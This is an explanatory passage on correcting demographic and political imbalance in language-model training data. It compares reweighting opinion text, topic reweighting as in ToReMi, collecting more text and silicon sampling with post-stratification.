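Liu and colleagues found that whether a political lean survives later training depends on the method. However, they created the lean with fine-tuning, and a lean from pretraining might be harder or easier to remove. Santurkar and colleagues measured a reversal between income groups, which suggests that later training can even reverse a lean, although the two OpenAI models may have differed in other ways.

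Li and colleagues show that a model's skills can depend heavily on the order of training. A model that learned mathematics first and general knowledge second lost 17.74 points on GSM8K during the second stage and finished at 0.76%. With the order reversed, it finished at 36.62%. Opinions may fade less easily than mathematical ability, but a developer should not assume that weighting the text in an early stage will have a lasting effect. Mixing the weighted text in throughout pretraining would be safer, though the developer would still need to retest the model after post-training.

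### Weighting only text that expresses opinions

Limiting the weights to text that expresses opinions would protect most of what a model learns. If such text made up 10% of the corpus, and the group had written 0.5% of that text, the weights of 20 and 0.90 would apply only to that tenth of the corpus. By Kish's formula, the effective size of the whole corpus would then be about 85% of its actual size, instead of 36%. The model would still see the group's opinion pieces 20 times, but it would see code and encyclopedias as usual.

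Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) developed much of the method needed for this in *ToReMi*. They sorted documents into clusters by meaning, had a language model label each cluster with topics, and adjusted the topics' weights during training. They gave topics with above-average loss more weight early in training and less weight later, on the theory that text which was still hard to predict was probably noise. The weights could range from 0.1 to 5. On a small model with 124 million parameters, the method improved results on some language tests and worsened them on others. Zhu and colleagues aimed to improve performance and did not measure opinions.

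A topic label would also be too crude for this purpose. A page labeled "taxation" could be a statute or an angry blog post, so a developer would need a separate classifier for opinions and would have to check that it worked equally well on every group's writing. Opinions also influence text that states none, for example by affecting which events a newspaper reports. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, political leanings spread from a teacher model to its student even through answers to mathematics and general knowledge questions. Balancing the explicit opinions in a corpus would therefore leave some of the imbalance.

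### Collecting more text

Collecting more text from the group would address the scarcity directly. The group would need five times as much writing to reach 10% of the training text with four passes instead of 20. For a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, that means another 200 billion tokens, or about 15 million new contributors writing 10,000 words each. For a corpus of 100 billion tokens, it would take about 150,000 contributors, which is still a very large project.

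Some of the missing text may be among the documents that a developer's filters threw away. Sedova and colleagues compared training on the top 1% of documents, according to a quality filter, with training on a larger set from roughly the top 10%, mixing ordinary web text into both. After 30 billion tokens of training, the loss was 2.80 with the narrow set, which was repeated more often, and 2.33 with the broader one. Before repeating the text it kept from a group, a developer could likewise search the discarded documents for more of that group's writing. This would be especially useful where a filter had removed a large part of a group's writing, as the block list did with African American Language.

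New text also adds writing from people who were not in the corpus before, which weighting can't do. The volunteers would still be a self-selected sample, but the developer could ask for their consent and record their characteristics instead of guessing them. Having a model write the missing text would be much cheaper, but the result would reflect how that model represents the group.

### Describing a population to a finished model

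A developer can also leave the training data alone and correct the balance when using the model. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, proposed this for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and called it silicon sampling. They wrote a short first-person description of each participant in a real survey, including characteristics such as age, race, gender and political views, and had GPT-3 continue it with an answer. For a view V and a description B, the estimate for the population is

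P(V) = Σ P(V given B) × P(B)

The mix of people behind GPT-3's training text, P(B), skews toward those who write online. Silicon sampling replaces this mix with the one in a representative survey. This is post-stratification using the model's answers instead of people's, and it can correct the same imbalance as pretraining weights without repeating any text.

Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 list words to describe Democrats and Republicans from the point of view of each survey participant. They then showed 2,873 people a mixture of lists by GPT-3 and by humans. These judges thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. The researchers also report that GPT-3 reproduced relationships between people's characteristics, attitudes and voting.

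The method works only if P(V given B) is accurate. Suppose that 70% of younger people and 40% of older people hold a view, and that 45% of the population is young. The true share of the population holding the view is 53.5%. If a model gives 60% and 50% instead, the estimate is 54.5%, only one point too high, even though the model shrinks the gap between the groups from 30 points to 10. Boelaert and colleagues and *Population Fidelity* later found errors of this kind. Argyle and colleagues recommend testing a model on each subject and group before relying on it.

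Such tests matter most for groups that wrote little of the pretraining text. A description of a 75-year-old farmer gives a model no new information about what farmers of that age think, so its answer may repeat a stereotype written by other people. Silicon sampling also estimates opinions, but most chatbot users want a single answer. A developer could use the estimates to decide how the assistant should respond, but would then be relying on a model's guesses about the public when it could ask the public directly.
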